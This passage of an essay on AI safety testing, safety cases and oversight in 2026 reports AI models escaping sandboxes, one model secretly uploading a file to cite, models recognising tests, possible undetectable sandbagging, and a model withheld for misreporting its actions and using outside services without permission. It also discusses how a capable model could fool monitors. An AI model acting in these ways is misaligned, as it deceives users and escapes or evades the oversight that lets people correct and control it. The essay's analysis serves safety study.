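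A bigger limitation is that the agents needed a test for each failure before they could reduce it. Researchers found by accident that training on insecure code leads to broad misbehaviour, and nobody had a test for it before then. The agents also needed quick results. Each made about thirty attempts in two days, but could have made only one in that time if the failure appeared only after a model had worked continuously for two days.

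### Whether people can afford the failures

Trial and error works well when people can survive the failures, tests resemble real use, and the system behaves the same way during tests as it does outside them. AI met these conditions unevenly in 2026.

People have survived the failures so far. During testing in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It kept one large run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new requirements.

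On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

Both sides can find support in these events. The failures happened while people could still contain them, and OpenAI learned from them, as Christiano would expect. But the July repairs didn't prevent another escape in September. The July test also harmed an outside company, the kind of harm that testing a boiler with cold water is meant to avoid. And surviving these failures can't show that people would survive the failure of a much more capable model, because such a model has not yet failed.

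The escapes also show that knowing how a system was built doesn't guarantee control of it, especially when a capable AI is searching it for weaknesses. Engineers had designed the sandbox and the network, rather than growing them like the models, and could read every line of their code, but the models still found gaps.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

Developers repeatedly found failures in use that their tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long-running tasks, that misbehaved in new ways when employees used it. OpenAI withdrew the model, created new tests and safeguards based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

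Some of these failures would have been very hard to anticipate. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six incidents. In one, a user asked an OpenAI model for a list of large lakes. The model found the right answer but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without telling the user.

Developers can add a test for each failure they find. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that this process can work if developers use failures to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching symptoms causes more problems later. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for its incidents, but it found that biased reasoning, which contributed to them, had become less common in its newer models. It suspects that changes in training are responsible. These changes seem to help, although no one can fully explain why yet.

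### Whether models behave the same way in tests

Drug researchers have to account for people reacting to being in a trial. Patients often feel better simply because they expect a treatment to work, so in many trials neither they nor their doctors know who is receiving the real drug. Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a harder version of the problem, because their software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust until the test was over. Researchers measured the exhaust while driving and found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

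Some AI models can also tell a test from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A developer who picks the version with the best test results may end up with the one that is best at recognising tests.

Developers can try to control a model they don't understand by monitoring it while people use it. Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this works less well for Astra than for earlier models. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its documentation for Astra that if the model secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

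AI meets this condition least well of the three, and Amodei's argument is strongest here. More tests of the same kind can't show how a model behaves when it detects that it isn't being tested. Even partial knowledge of its internals can help. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used such knowledge to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested.

### What a safety case has to claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries. Safety cases shift the burden of proof from critics, who normally must find something wrong with a model, to developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

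*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can claim that the system is unable to cause one, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted even though it could do harm, or that AI advisers with a good record judge it safe. As models improve, the claim of inability gets harder to defend, so developers depend more on controls and trust.

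On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

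The guidelines cover how developers align a model during training, contain it and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should check the training tasks for loopholes, penalise models that exploit them, and keep records that a model can't alter. The programs that grade a model's work shouldn't see its written reasoning, since training could otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model would need a further case before release.

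Most of the claims in such a case depend on tests or monitoring:

| Claim | Main support today |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward dangerous behaviour | Reviews of the training tasks, and tests |
| The model does not tend to deceive people or exceed its instructions | Tests, and records of use inside the company |
| The model can't leave its sandbox | Attempts to break out, and ordinary security engineering |
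| People would notice misbehaviour and stop it in time | Live monitoring, and tests of the monitors |
| A more capable successor will behave as well | Extrapolation from earlier models |

Theory plays little part in these controls. Security engineers can reason about the sandbox from its design, but none of the claims about the model's behaviour follows from its architecture, data and training. Even the monitors that read a model's internal activity just match patterns. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitors check this activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes.

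Aircraft makers combine calculation with testing. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load that its engineers expected in service. The rules required 150%. The engineers could learn so much from one test because they could calculate the loads in flight and knew how metal responds to them. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world probably infeasible, but hopes that safety cases will put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

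It's hard to calculate such a limit even with several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 100 escape attempts, and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, a model gets past both once in 10,000 attempts. But a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at fooling the monitor. If it fools the monitor in half of its escapes, the rate is one in 200, 50 times as high. Nobody yet has a theory for calculating the actual rate.

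### Who checks the argument

Boiler codes worked partly because inspectors and insurers enforced them. AI companies still write most of their own rules, and can change them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, and withdrew this commitment in February 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the companies aren't nearly careful enough and that better rules won't be enough without a better culture.

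Outsiders are starting to get more access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether it would show in their reasoning. Another, Goodfire, will study models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

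OpenAI has also suggested common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7. Developers can forecast the loss before training, so they would know in advance whether a run was likely to cross such a threshold. But the proposal does not set the threshold, and nobody can derive from a given perplexity what a model will be able to do or how strong its safeguards need to be.

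### A model withheld because of its test results

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported two reasons. The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it was more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside services even when this might be unsafe.

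The tests worked here, because OpenAI found the problems before it released the model to the public. It didn't need to know their cause to make the decision, just as a doctor can withdraw a drug that harms patients without knowing how it harms them.

A bad test result is much stronger evidence than a good one. A model that deceives people in a test can and will do so in at least some circumstances. A model that passes may be honest, but it may also have recognised the test, or the test may have missed the relevant situation. Tests therefore give stronger grounds for holding a model back than for releasing it. OpenAI relied largely on tests when it described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor.

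They also don't tell developers how to repair the model. OpenAI hopes to build later versions of GPT-6 by applying further reinforcement learning to the same base model. It has no theory that connects training to behaviour, so it has to train another version and test again. With such a theory, it could have predicted that the new model would be less honest and changed the training beforehand.

### Whether theory would speed up AI as well

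Better theory could also make AI more dangerous by helping developers build more capable models sooner. The clearest example is μP, which reduces the compute needed to tune large models but doesn't directly improve safety. Interpretability research can have similar effects. In 2022, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed a new kind of language model partly by testing whether it could continue repeated patterns, a skill interpretability researchers had found important in transformers.

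So far the effect has probably been small, since theory still plays little part in everyday practice. But if learning mechanics becomes as useful as its supporters hope, it will also be useful to people who want more capable models.

Whether a theory helps capabilities or safety more depends on what it predicts. One that improves average performance mostly helps capabilities, while a method for estimating rare failures mostly helps safety. But such a method could also bring powerful models into use sooner, because companies now hold models back for lack of evidence that they are safe. Safer boilers similarly let engineers use steam at higher pressure.

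Still, theory can add more to safety than to capabilities, because developers can usually improve performance by trial and error but can't deal with rare or hidden failures that way. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the same trade-off for interpretability in 2023 and recommended publishing by default, with exceptions for results that would mainly speed up capabilities. That rule seems reasonable for theory too, though anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in full will think even a small acceleration is too dangerous.
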